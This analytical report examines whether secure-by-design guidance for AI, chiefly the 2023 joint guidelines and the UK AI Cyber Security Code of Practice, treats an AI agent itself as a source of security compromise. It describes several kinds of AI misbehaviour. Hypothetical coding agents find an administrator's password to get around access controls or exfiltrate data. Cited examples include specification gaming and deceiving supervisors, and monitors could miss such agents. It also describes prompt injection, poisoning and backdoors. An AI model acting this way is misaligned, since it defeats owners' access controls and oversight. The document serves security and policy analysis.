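# Threat models in secure-by-design guidance for AI systems

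## Threat models, secure by design, and the possible sources of a compromise

Secure-by-design guidance for AI systems is advice on how to build and run software that contains machine learning so that it resists compromise. Most of it comes from government cyber security agencies and standards bodies. A compromise occurs when someone or something reads data, changes data or acts without the system owner's authorisation. The main documents are the 2023 guidelines led by British and American agencies, the UK's 2025 AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, and the baseline standard that ETSI, a European standards organisation, built on that code.

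Under secure-by-design guidance, developers should work out in advance what might go wrong and who might cause it. In ordinary software, the cause is nearly always a person, such as a criminal, a spy or a careless employee. With AI agents, which plan and carry out actions through tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser, the cause may also be the system itself. An agent may break security while pursuing a task that someone gave it, even without an attacker. Whether existing guidance anticipates this case depends on how "threat", "source" and "anticipate" are defined.

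### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a structured account of the threats to a system and the defences against them. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, defines it very broadly, as an organised picture of everything that affects an application's security. It usually covers assets (what needs protection), threat actors (who or what could cause harm), routes of attack, impacts and defences. For an online shop's support chatbot, the assets might be customers' order histories and the shop's reputation. The threat actor might be a fraudster who wants other people's addresses. The route could be a chat message worded to make the chatbot reveal someone else's order, and the impact could be a privacy breach and a fine. One defence would be a database rule that allows access only to the logged-in customer's records.

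Guides differ on the form of a threat model. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards body, starts with a clear description of the system, including a diagram of its components and the data that flows between them, and a dictionary that explains each one. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* includes a list of assumptions, which a team can check or challenge later as the threats change. This list matters more than it may seem to, because a software team would hardly think to write down an assumption such as "The only parties here with goals are people."

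The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied threat modelling to machine learning in its *Machine learning principles*. NCSC advises teams to trace how an attack on one model's confidentiality, integrity or availability would spread through the wider system. Teams should also ask what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, whether because of an attack or because of drift, where incoming data no longer resembles the data the model learned from. NCSC adds that teams cannot rely on the model itself to detect the problem.

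The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries, assets or techniques. That is sensible advice, but the choice of threat actors shapes all the analysis and testing that follow. A team that lists only people will ask how a person would get in, and will test its defences against people. A threat the team left out may still encounter a defence built for something else, but nobody will have checked whether that defence holds against it.

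### What secure by design asks of makers

Secure by design is the principle that manufacturers should build security into a product from the start and take responsibility for it, so that customers do not have to add it. An early joint statement is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in April 2023 with other American agencies and the cyber security agencies of six more countries. The agencies complained that manufacturers shipped vulnerable products, fixed them after customers had installed them, and left customers to apply the fixes at their own expense.

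CISA and its partners set out three principles. Makers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, be open about vulnerabilities, and put senior executives in charge of security. The agencies also advise makers to use programming languages that rule out common memory errors, list each product's components, and turn on the safest settings by default. CISA wants logging and multi-factor authentication to come at no extra cost. The agencies also recommend defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that the failure of one does not bring down the whole system. Their examples are narrow user privileges and sandboxes, which are closed-off environments that contain whatever goes wrong inside them.

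CISA and its partners call a product secure by design when it gives reasonable protection against "malicious cyber actors" who try to reach devices, data and connected infrastructure. They also tell manufacturers to draw up a threat model that addresses all potential threats, which is a much wider instruction. They probably mean only threats from malicious actors, because a footnote in the same guide explains even "safety" as protection of customers from malicious cyber activity. According to Wheeler's *Secure by Design* (2023), the edition of October 2023 grew from 14 pages to 36 but kept the same themes and structure. *Technology by Policy* (2024), a summary of the new edition by the vendor Carahsoft, still includes malicious actors in the definition.

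### Attacks on machine learning

Guidance for AI adds adversarial machine learning to the ordinary threats against software. The term covers attacks that exploit weaknesses in machine-learning components, which NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* defines to include hardware, workflows and supply chains. According to the *Guidelines*, an attacker may degrade the model's performance, enable users to take unauthorized actions, or extract sensitive information about the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues attacks in detail. Four of them matter most for the guidance.

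Data poisoning means planting corrupted examples in a model's training data. An attacker might buy some of the web domains that a public dataset links to and replace their content, so that the model learns a fault the attacker can trigger later.

Prompt injection is text planted in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. An agent that reads an email containing such text may forward private messages or run the attacker's code.

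In model extraction, an attacker sends a model specially chosen queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build a copy. Researchers have recovered parts of the internal structure of commercial language models this way.

A model's supplier may tamper with it by hiding a backdoor, a fault that only a particular input triggers. Such backdoors can survive both fine-tuning by a customer and further safety training.

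All of these need an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and they exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Their index entry "Misaligned Outputs" also involves an attacker, who plants instructions to make the content serve the attacker's aims. AI researchers generally use "misaligned" differently, for a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

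### Five possible sources of a compromise

The source of a compromise is whoever or whatever starts the chain of events that breaks security. The instrument is what the source uses, such as a stolen password, a virus, or sometimes an AI system. A compromise of an AI system has five possible sources.

1. An outside attacker: a person, group or state with no rightful access, who breaks in or plants something for the system to read.
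2. A user who misuses the system. This person has rightful access and turns it to ends that the owner forbids, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the restrictions on a model's output.
3. A supplier or insider who tampers with the system, its training data or its components before or during use.
4. A malfunction, in which the system does the wrong thing through error. Drift is one cause and a misread instruction is another.
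5. The system itself, when it takes unauthorised, security-breaking actions because they advance its objective and no attacker is directing it.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish outsiders from users in much the same way. In direct prompting attacks, the attacker is the system's main user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the main user is often the victim. They also give a reason to treat suppliers and insiders as separate from both groups. Theorists have described backdoors that no test could detect, and if these became practical, the best remaining protection would be to keep untrustworthy people out of the supply chain.

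The last source on the list, the system itself, needs the most care. A system chooses an action in the same sense that a chess program chooses a move, by selecting the one that scores best against its objective. This implies nothing about consciousness or malice. The objective may be the task that a user typed in, or something that training instilled without anyone intending it.

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). According to *NIST RFI*, a news report by Quantum Zeitgeist, CAISI described risks from adversarial data, risks from insecure models, and harmful behaviour that arises without any malicious input. Its examples of such behaviour were misaligned goals and specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its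 instructions but defeats their purpose. A request for information does not give developers guidance to follow. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents widely agreed that the fundamentals of cyber security still apply to agents but need adapting.

Older lists of sources have no obvious place for a misbehaving AI agent. A taxonomy of operational cyber risks from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2010) has one class for people's actions, whether inadvertent or deliberate, and another for failures of systems and technology. The standard American method, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), has four kinds of source, which The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification* lists as adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. In NIST's method,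 adversaries are individuals, groups, organisations or states, and software failure falls under "structural". An analyst would presumably put a misbehaving agent under "structural" too. But the method also describes adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting. If an agent is looking for a way into a particular database, it is more useful to ask about at least its capability and targeting than to treat it as a software failure.

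### Two hard boundaries

Prompt injection can look very much like a system acting by itself. Suppose an agent reads a web page in which hidden text tells it to email a file to a stranger, and it does so. The agent carried out every forbidden step, and the logs show only the agent's actions. But the attacker started the chain of events by planting the text, so the attacker is the source of the compromise and the agent is the instrument. A useful test is whether the action would still have happened without the planted text.

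The test does not settle every case. If someone trained a backdoor into a model years ago, that person is the source, but until investigators find the trigger, they may be unable to tell the case apart from a system acting without direction. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may not be able to audit a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, as they often can open-source code. In a mixed case, an attacker might use text to ask for one small thing and the agent might go well beyond it. The attacker is still the source by definition, though an honest incident report would describe the extra steps separately. Some bad instructions have no attacker behind them. If an agent finds "turn off the firewall first" in an old set-up guide and obeys, this is a malfunction, because the agent has misread advice meant for another situation.

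The boundary between a malfunction and the system as source is harder to draw because it is a matter of degree. A fraud detector that loses accuracy as shoppers change their habits is malfunctioning. So is an agent that takes "clear out the old backups" to mean all the backups. If something blocked them, either one would stop or repeat the same mistake. But if access controls block the agent's request to delete, the agent might search the machine, find an administrator's password in a configuration file and use it. The request to delete all the backups came from a misreading, but "error" is a poor word for using the password, because the agent chose to do that to get around the access controls.

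Adapting after a block is the main sign that a system is doing more than malfunctioning, but it is not enough on its own. Ordinary software that fails to download a file from one server will try another, which is acceptable because the owner approved both. The case is different when the new route is unauthorised and the system takes it because it serves the objective. Even then, people can disagree about a given incident. A manager who wrote "do whatever it takes" may have authorised more than he meant to, or the agent may have read too much into a figure of speech. There are also many intermediate steps between retrying with different settings and searching for someone else's password, and one incident can involve several of them.

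NCSC's advice to plan for a rise in the error rate works well for defenders dealing with drift, but it may not help them against an agent that gets round a block, because the agent may finish its task without producing any errors.

### Three degrees of anticipation

An agency or standards body that writes guidance can anticipate a possible source of compromise in three degrees. The most explicit is to name the source as a threat. Developers who follow the guidance then have to include it in their threat model, consider how it could do harm, and choose defences against it.

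Some guidance covers the source less directly, as failure or unexpected behaviour. In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies ask developers to understand the impacts if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". In its machine-learning principles, NCSC likewise wants teams to be ready for a model that fails "either unintentionally or because of an adversary". This wording is broad enough to include both an agent that steals a password and a chatbot that answers in the wrong language, so a developer could plan only for the chatbot and think they had done enough.

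At the weakest degree, guidance limits the source only through general controls, which are safeguards that reduce harm whatever its source. For example, the agencies' 2023 guidelines recommend restricting the actions that an AI component can trigger and applying least privilege, which means granting no more access than a task requires. These measures constrain both hijacked and misbehaving agents, even if the agencies had only hijackers in mind.

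Some passages are hard to classify and are best judged by the danger they address in context. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, suggest that designers assume a model with access to sensitive data may leak it, and that a model able to take undesirable actions may take them. Read alone, this comes close to naming the system itself as a threat. But the suggestion appears in a discussion of prompt injection and assumes that a model will produce malicious output "if it is exposed to malicious actors", so it is best counted as a general control designed with an attacker in mind.

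The degrees apply to each source separately. An agency may name outside attackers, cover drift as a failure, and only limit what the system itself can do. The degrees also don't measure how much protection developers get. A strict but unexplained limit on permissions may stop more harm than a page of warnings about misbehaving agents. Naming a source mostly affects what people think to check, since a team that has tested its limits against intruders may never have tested them against its own agent.

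Suppose a company's engineers use a coding agent, which writes and runs software for them. The agent holds a credential, a secret key that gives it access to other systems in the company's name. Customer data then ends up outside the company. The cause could be an outside attacker, a user who misused the agent, a supplier or insider who tampered with it, a malfunction, or the agent itself.

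## The 2023 joint guidelines for secure AI system development

In November 2023, 23 government bodies published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, a short document on how to build and run AI systems securely. NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work and developed the text with CISA. According to NCSC's press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, agencies from 18 countries, including all G7 members, endorsed it. The National Security Agency and the FBI also signed for the United States.

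NCSC credits 17 outside organisations with contributing, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Even if the guidelines leave out the AI system as a possible source of a compromise, someone involved had very likely heard of the idea.

The agencies more likely thought of compromises by the AI system itself as someone else's job. The guidelines came out less than four weeks after the first AI Safety Summit, where governments discussed the risks of the most advanced AI. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a blog post by Claire W of NCSC's cyber policy team, describes them as specifically about cyber security and complementary to other work, such as the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A compromise that starts with the system itself fits badly into this division of labour because it is both a safety problem and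 a security breach.

The guidelines are voluntary, but they may still have some legal effect. In *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes that many American laws require "reasonable" security and that regulators may use the guidelines to decide what is reasonable for AI. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* also cites the guidelines.

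### Providers and the four parts of the life cycle

The guidelines are mainly for providers. The NCSC defines a provider as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This includes companies that train their own models and companies that build products on someone else's model.

The simplest arrangement has two parties, a provider who designs and maintains the system and a user who "provides inputs and receives outputs". The agencies acknowledge that this is becoming uncommon, because providers now build on each other's models, data and services. They say that whoever provides a component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the chain and tell them about any remaining risks. All the complications they consider are additional people and companies, and they still treat the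 AI system as something that turns inputs into outputs.

The advice follows a system's life cycle in four parts:

- Secure design covers staff awareness, threat modelling and the choice of model.
- Secure development covers the supply chain, documentation, the protection of assets such as training data, and technical debt, meaning shortcuts that developers will have to pay for later.
- Secure deployment covers the protection of infrastructure and models, plans for incidents, and testing before release.
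- Secure operation and maintenance covers monitoring, updates and the sharing of lessons.

The agencies write each item as a description of what a good provider already does ("you apply", "you recognise"). A provider can't tell from this wording which items are essential, and qualifiers such as "appropriate" and "if necessary" leave a lot to its judgement.

### Attackers as the cause of unintended behaviour

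In the section on why AI security is different, NCSC and its partners define AI as machine learning, which produces "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" from patterns in data. The guidelines cover all types of machine learning, "not just frontier models" (the most capable ones), as CISA (2023) put it in its announcement. An agent that runs code falls under the definition because it contains a model, but the definition doesn't mention carrying out decisions, which distinguishes an agent from a system that only gives advice.

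The agencies then identify the new danger as adversarial machine learning, which "enables attackers to cause unintended behaviours" in these systems. "Unintended" here means unintended by the developer, since the attacker wants the behaviour. The definition doesn't cover behaviour that nobody intended, although the phrase "unintended behaviours" could also describe an AI system that misbehaves without being attacked.

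The same assumption appears elsewhere in the guidelines. Under them, providers should adapt the advice to their own situation because methods of attack vary with "the adversary targeting the AI system". Providers should also consider whether their data makes them a valuable target, and whether threats will grow as AI makes new automated attacks possible. In that last case, AI takes part in the attack only as a tool that somebody uses. Davis Wright Tremaine understood the threat in the same way, telling its clients about attackers who exploit weaknesses in machine learning to make a system reach wrong or harmful decisions.

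The guidelines refer readers to a companion document, NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), for details on choosing a model. NCSC developed these principles by "red teaming" a generic machine-learning workflow: its staff went through the steps of building and running a model while playing the attacker. This is a good way to find out what an attacker could do at each step, but a poor way to find out what a system might do when nobody is attacking it. NCSC also added questions about failure, such as what would happen to the wider system if the machine-learning component stopped operating as intended.

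### Passages that come near the system as source

The guidelines never name the AI system itself as a threat, which would be the most explicit way to anticipate that threat. Several passages come close, but they differ in how much they cover.

The nearest passage is in the advice on threat modelling, where NCSC and its partners want providers to understand the impact on the system, its users, organisations and wider society if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". This is the middle degree of anticipation. What the phrase covers depends partly on what the agencies meant elsewhere.

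If an AI component needs to trigger actions, such as amending files or sending output to other systems, the agencies recommend "appropriate restrictions" on what it can do, with "external AI and non-AI fail-safes if necessary". One such fail-safe might be a rule outside a coding agent that rejects any command to delete the customer database, whatever reason the agent gives. The agencies don't explain what the restrictions are meant to guard against.

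NCSC had explained the idea in its 2022 principles. It said that teams can often make up for a model's limitations by surrounding it with components that don't use machine learning, such as if-then rules, although this may make the model less useful. These components were meant to limit the damage if someone compromised the model, so the restrictions are a general control designed with an attacker in mind.

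The guidelines also recommend least privilege, but in a list about user interaction, where it limits access to the system's functions and so mainly restricts what people can do with the system. In the part on development, NCSC and its partners call for controls on the data that AI systems themselves can access. This is also a general control, but it is more relevant to an agent that searches for passwords.

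The guidelines advise providers to scan and isolate third-party models and treat them as "untrusted third-party code". The stated concern is remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine, rather than distrust of the model itself. A model file can contain code that runs when a developer loads it, and NCSC cites a demonstration with a malicious layer in a model for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. In its current machine-learning principles, NCSC explains that an attacker can exploit a model file without affecting the model itself. It also describes researchers who altered a language model to give false output and uploaded it to a public site disguised as a popular one.

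In all these cases, the hostile party is the supplier or someone posing as one. The guidelines therefore name the supplier as a threat, and limit the system itself only through a general control, the sandbox. This control applies only to models from outside, although a company can also instil an unwanted objective in a model it trains in-house. A scanner that looks for hidden code would also miss a model that had learned to get around access controls if its file contained no such code.

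NCSC and its partners give a long list of considerations for choosing a model, including the size of the training data, the number of parameters and the ability to "align, interpret and explain your model's outputs". The examples in brackets point to debugging, audit and regulatory compliance as the reasons for this last item. "Align" here applies to the model's outputs, but to an AI researcher the word suggests the system's goals, so the item can look like a reference to the system itself as a source of threat.

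NCSC gives better security reasons in its current principles. A team that understands its model can detect anomalous behaviour, predict how the model will react to unfamiliar inputs, and see when it needs outside rules to constrain the model's effects. NCSC advises teams to start with simple, highly interpretable techniques and to use neural networks only as a deliberate choice. This treats unpredictability as a property of the model, so it reaches the middle degree. But the advice is least useful for the most unpredictable systems. For example, a company that wants a coding agent needs a large neural network and can't replace it with a decision tree that an auditor could read.

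The guidelines advise providers to monitor a running system's outputs and performance so that they notice sudden and gradual changes in behaviour that affect security. NCSC and its partners list intrusion, compromise and "natural data drift" as possible causes. Drift is a malfunction, so the guidelines explicitly cover malfunctions. Monitoring is only a general control against threats that come from the AI system itself.

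The monitoring that the guidelines recommend is meant to detect changes in behaviour. If a coding agent has searched configuration files for passwords since its first day, a monitoring tool that learned what is normal from the agent's first month would treat the searches as normal. If an alarm did go off, an analyst following the guidelines would look for an intruder or for drift. The agencies also recommend logging inputs, including prompts and queries, for investigations of compromise or misuse, but those prompts would probably look innocent if nobody had attacked or misused the agent.

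NCSC and its partners were aware that a model may be able to do dangerous things. In their advice on protecting assets, they say providers should protect assessments containing information about "potentially unsafe capabilities and failure modes", because an attacker could use them. They also want providers to explain riskier capabilities to users and require them to opt in before using them. The first recommendation addresses the risk that the wrong person reads about a capability, and the second addresses the risk that a user turns it on without understanding it. Neither addresses a system that uses the capability when nobody asked it to.

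### Safety tests and reinforcement learning

NCSC and its partners tell providers to release a system only after a security evaluation, such as benchmarking or red teaming, and add in brackets that other tests, "such as safety or fairness", are out of scope. They seem to assume that providers will run safety tests as well. But many companies would call a test of whether an agent would steal a password to finish its task a safety test, so a provider could follow all of the security advice without running it.

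Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) separate safety from security in much the same way. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, they advise AI companies to plan for both security incidents, such as cyberattacks, and safety incidents, in which AI systems behave in an unintended and destructive manner. An agent that breaks into a database on its own fits both descriptions. If a company has a separate team for each, the security team may treat the agent's behaviour as a safety matter, while the safety team may assume that passwords and permissions are the security team's responsibility.

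The introduction to the guidelines may encourage this. NCSC and its partners call cyber security "a necessary precondition" for the safety of AI systems, which is true because nobody can vouch for the behaviour of a system that an intruder controls. But a system that behaves unsafely can also break security, which the agencies do not mention.

Another limit is that the companion principles don't specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards for good results, and learns to repeat whatever earned the most. NCSC left it out in 2022 "because of its unique development workflow" and thought further security considerations "may be necessary". A revised version followed in May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *UK*, a notice on a regulatory news service. NCSC still leaves reinforcement learning out of the current text, but now considers additional measures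 "likely required".

NCSC's reason for the omission has to do with how developers work, and there is no sign that it was avoiding the subject of misbehaving systems. The omission still affects that subject more than most. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players could also score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it earned more points there than by completing the course, even though it kept crashing and set its own boat on fire. No attacker had tampered with anything, and the developers hadn't thought of this way to get a high score.

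The exclusion of reinforcement learning may have looked minor in 2022, since a security agency has little interest in applications such as racing games. It matters much more now that AI companies use reinforcement learning to train the language models inside their agents. The 2023 guidelines cover all types of machine learning, so they apply to these agents, but the agents' providers lack the detailed companion advice that other providers get.

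### Rogue AI in the further reading

The guidelines' further reading list includes the *Overview* by Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It is the clearest account a reader can reach from the guidelines of the AI system itself as the source of a threat. The *Overview* divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems, accidents in organisations, and "rogue AIs", which are systems that pursue goals against human interests. It describes the cause of this last risk as "internal", and the causes of the others as intentional, structural and accidental.

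They describe four ways it could happen. A system may optimise a flawed measure of what people want, as the racing agent did. Its goals may drift as it adapts to new circumstances. It may seek power, because money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. It may also deceive its supervisors by behaving well only while they are watching.

Some of the consequences that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine are ordinary security breaches committed by an AI. A rogue AI might steal money from bank accounts through cyberattacks, or copy its own weights to poorly monitored data centres to make itself hard to remove. They also argue that an oil spill is difficult to clean up but doesn't resist the attempt, whereas a system with its own goals would be "actively adversarial". A threat modeller would recognise this as close to the difference between a malfunction and an agent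 that looks for another way in after being blocked.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the mechanisms behind rogue AI "more speculative" than the other risks, and goal drift the most speculative of all. Their examples in 2023 were modest. In one, a robot arm trained to grasp a ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to succeed. In another, an anonymous project called ChaosGPT turned a language model into an agent with instructions to destroy humanity. It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it couldn't hack computers or carry out long-term plans. The source of that threat was also the person who gave the instructions. An agency that wanted to base its advice on known attacks had a fair reason to leave rogue AI to researchers.

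The guidelines include the *Overview* in a reading list, alongside international standards and free tools for testing models, which gives it very little weight. NCSC describes it in one sentence, as a document on "areas of risk posed by AI", and doesn't mention rogue systems. According to the disclaimer at the front, references to third-party material are for information only and don't imply endorsement. Providers can follow every recommendation in the guidelines without reading the *Overview*.

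The agencies also did not adopt the paper's advice. The Center for AI Safety recommends that nobody deploy AI in high-risk settings, such as pursuing open-ended goals autonomously or overseeing critical infrastructure, unless it has been proven safe. The guidelines contain no such condition and recommend only appropriate restrictions on what an AI component can do. The listing does show that at least one drafter knew the paper and thought it worth reading. That could support a broad interpretation of "behaves unexpectedly", but it could equally suggest that the drafters knew about rogue AI and deliberately left it out of the main text.

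### How much "behaves unexpectedly" covers

The word "or" in "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly" supports a broad interpretation. If "behaves unexpectedly" covered only the results of an attack, it would add nothing to "is compromised". It must therefore include behaviour without an attacker, and the guidelines set no limit on the cause. They also call for a "holistic" assessment that includes effects on wider society, which goes further than most security assessments.

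Providers can also assess an event's impact without knowing its cause. If a coding agent sends customer data to an outside server, the customers suffer the same loss whether a hijacker or the agent started it. The external fail-safes support the same reading, because providers would have little need for them if they could rely on the component to restrain itself. On this reading, the agencies included the system as a possible source of harm and sensibly avoided a list of causes that would soon go out of date.

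On a narrow interpretation, unexpected behaviour means that a model starts giving wrong answers. The case for this interpretation comes from the surrounding text. In the introduction, the agencies attribute "unintended behaviours" to attackers. In the sentence after "behaves unexpectedly", they tell providers to assess AI-specific threats, and a note there links to an introduction to adversarial machine learning from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Another note links to OWASP's page on threat modelling, but OWASP's definition is broad enough to fit either interpretation. The next paragraph is about the system's value as a target. When the agencies explain a change in behaviour that no attacker caused, they attribute it to drift.

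The wording allows the broad interpretation, but the drafters probably had the narrow one in mind. Their intent matters more for developers, because although "behaves unexpectedly" can cover agents that steal passwords, a developer who isn't already worried about that threat won't learn about it from the phrase.

The argument from impact is the best one on the broad side, but it covers only estimating the damage. A team also has to choose defences, which depend on the cause. If the data left through a mistaken upload, blocking that upload may be enough, but if the agent was looking for any route that would finish its task, the team has to ask what it will try next. The guidelines therefore only just reach the middle degree of anticipation.

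Claire W reports that NCSC and CISA promised to review the guidelines regularly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's web edition (2023) was last updated on 27 November 2023, the day the guidelines first appeared. NCSC has revised its machine-learning principles since then, but kept the 2022 wording on how a model can fail.

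## The UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. DSIT based the Code on the 2023 joint guidelines but wrote it in a stricter form. It has 13 principles, divided into numbered provisions that name who should carry them out. Provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The Code is voluntary, but DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security*, published the same day, states that organisations that choose to follow it are expected to meet at least all the "shall" provisions.

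DSIT also published an earlier draft and a summary of the comments on it, which makes the drafting history unusually easy to follow. Between the draft and the final text, DSIT removed several passages that might have covered a misbehaving AI system and added a few.

### From the draft to the Code

DSIT published the draft on 15 May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. Two days earlier, in its *Letter to the Chair of the Communications and Digital Committee* (2024), DSIT had told the House of Lords that the call would run for eight weeks, but it ran for twelve, until 9 August. DSIT proposed a voluntary UK code first, then a global standard based on it, which ETSI would develop.

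DSIT had commissioned research to support the proposal. In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI and another 13% weren't sure. A separate risk assessment examined how "malicious actors" could exploit weaknesses in AI systems. It found 22 examples of attacks, only a few of them outside research. Because the researchers were looking for attacks, they were unlikely to find a system that breached security without an attacker. But DSIT accepted researchers' demonstrations as evidence, so a threat could be included even if it hadn't yet caused a real incident.

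DSIT received 123 responses, about two thirds of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the two-part plan, 80% supported it and 11% opposed it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures are weak evidence of whether respondents thought the list of threats was complete. Only 45% said the Code had enough detail, though DSIT described this as "a majority". DSIT commissioned an implementation guide to supply more detail.

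Some respondents objected to the plan for a voluntary national code. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, reports in *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) that most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code. BCS, the professional body for IT, wanted a mandatory one. *Cyber Security of AI Call for views* (Penketh, 2024) reports that the chair of BCS's security group argued that much of the market would ignore a voluntary code. DSIT kept the Code voluntary and added a thirteenth principle, on the secure disposal of data and models.

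The Code is voluntary, but its wording could still become more important. techUK pointed out that the government had turned an earlier voluntary code into law after too few companies followed it. DSIT also promised on the Code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), to update the text to match ETSI's standard, but the page still listed no update in May 2026.

### Risks to AI and risks from AI

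In its call for views, DSIT wrote that it was concerned with threats to the security of AI, and it excluded both safety and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI". This is the most important statement on whether the Code anticipates a compromise by the AI system itself. DSIT repeated the exclusion in a footnote to its response, but the Code omits it, so a developer who reads only the Code won't know about it.

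DSIT was probably thinking of people who use AI to commit crimes, for example to write malware. Elsewhere in the call, DSIT mentions separate government work on "risks stemming from the misuse of AI technologies". But an agent that breaks into another company's database without being told to is also a cyber security risk that stems from AI, and the wording excludes it whether or not DSIT had it in mind.

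The exclusion is harder to apply when an agent harms its owner. Suppose a company's coding agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to copy the company's customer records. This is a risk to the company's AI system, which includes the data and credentials around the model, but it also comes from that system. DSIT seems to have assumed that no risk would be both.

The Code covers frontier AI, so an organisation that follows it has to protect a frontier model from attackers. DSIT left other parts of government to deal with harm the model might cause to others.

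### Autonomy and safety in the responses

When DSIT asked whether the Code lacked any principles or provisions, half of the 100 respondents who answered said yes, and 48 explained what they wanted. DSIT reports that a "significant amount" of this feedback was about ethics, bias, safety and similar subjects. It rejected these suggestions because other teams in the department handled those subjects and the Code covered only security risks to AI.

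In the same answer, DSIT said that research at the AI Safety Institute, as the government's AI testing body was then called, covered "the capacity for systems to act autonomously and evade human oversight". So DSIT knew about the idea of a system that gets around its controls and treated it as the institute's responsibility. DSIT also promised binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

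There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. DSIT wanted a baseline that small businesses could follow, and they can't investigate whether a language model is likely to evade oversight, as the institute's specialists could. But an agent's operator makes many of the decisions that limit it. A firm that deploys a coding agent, for example, decides which passwords the agent can reach. The Code was the obvious place to tell firms to consider what an agent might do with those passwords, since neither the institute's tests nor a law for a handful of developers would provide that guidance.

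DSIT also asked whether there were additional cyber security risks to AI, "such as those linked to Frontier AI". Of 99 respondents, 46% said there were, and 43 respondents gave details. DSIT lists risks from frontier AI among the frequent themes but doesn't say what they were. It replied that "quite a few" of the risks raised were outside the scope of the Code. Its summary doesn't list loss of control as a theme, but a respondent may have mentioned it, because DSIT grouped the comments into broad categories.

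At least one organisation, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), wrote about autonomy. In its response, *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI*, it asked how the Code's roles would apply to autonomous vehicles, such as whether the end-user of a self-driving farm machine would be its driver or its operator. The IET also thought DSIT's risk assessment had neglected machines that keep learning while in use, which might make wrong decisions while people believed they were working properly. An unnoticed malfunction of this kind is quite different from a system taking unauthorised actions to reach its objective.

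The IET suggested that sometimes "the best way to monitor AI is for AI to monitor AI", because the most advanced models don't work like rule-based software. DSIT's summary doesn't discuss this idea, and the final Code has no special guidance on autonomous machines.

### The threats that the provisions describe

The Code's threat model centres on Provision 3.1, under which developers and system operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". DSIT adds that threat modelling should address "AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". In model inversion, an attacker studies a model's outputs to infer sensitive information about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.

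All three examples require an attacker, and two of them are threats to privacy that have little to do with what an agent can do. Indirect prompt injection would have been a more useful example for agents, but DSIT mentions it only in the introduction. The words "such as" allow other examples, though these would presumably be attacks too. A developer who wants to treat the system itself as a threat can rely on the first part of the provision, where "threats" isn't limited to attacks, but nothing in 3.1 suggests doing so.

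The draft Code did more to encourage teams to start from what an AI component might do. In its version of 3.1, DSIT repeated the 2023 guidelines' advice to consider what happens if an AI component "becomes compromised or behaves unexpectedly". It also suggested that developers consider all possible outputs from AI components, "including worst case scenarios". Both were suggestions rather than requirements, and neither is in the final Code.

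Provision 12.2, on monitoring, still includes unexpected behaviour. It says system operators should analyse their logs for anomalies, breaches and "unexpected behaviour over time", and DSIT gives data drift and data poisoning as example causes. This reaches the middle degree of anticipation, failure or unexpected behaviour. Operators would probably look for malfunctions and attacks, since the examples are one of each. The phrase has also moved from threat modelling to maintenance. An operator who follows 12.2 may notice that an agent has misbehaved, but nobody has to consider that possibility while designing the system.

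Provision 2.2 is stronger in one way, because it is a "shall": developers and system operators must ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". DSIT added it after a few respondents suggested the wording. The provision doesn't specify a cause for "AI system failure", so it also covers the middle degree, but only barely. An agent that uses a stolen password to finish its task hasn't failed in the ordinary sense, and it may have done exactly what its user asked.

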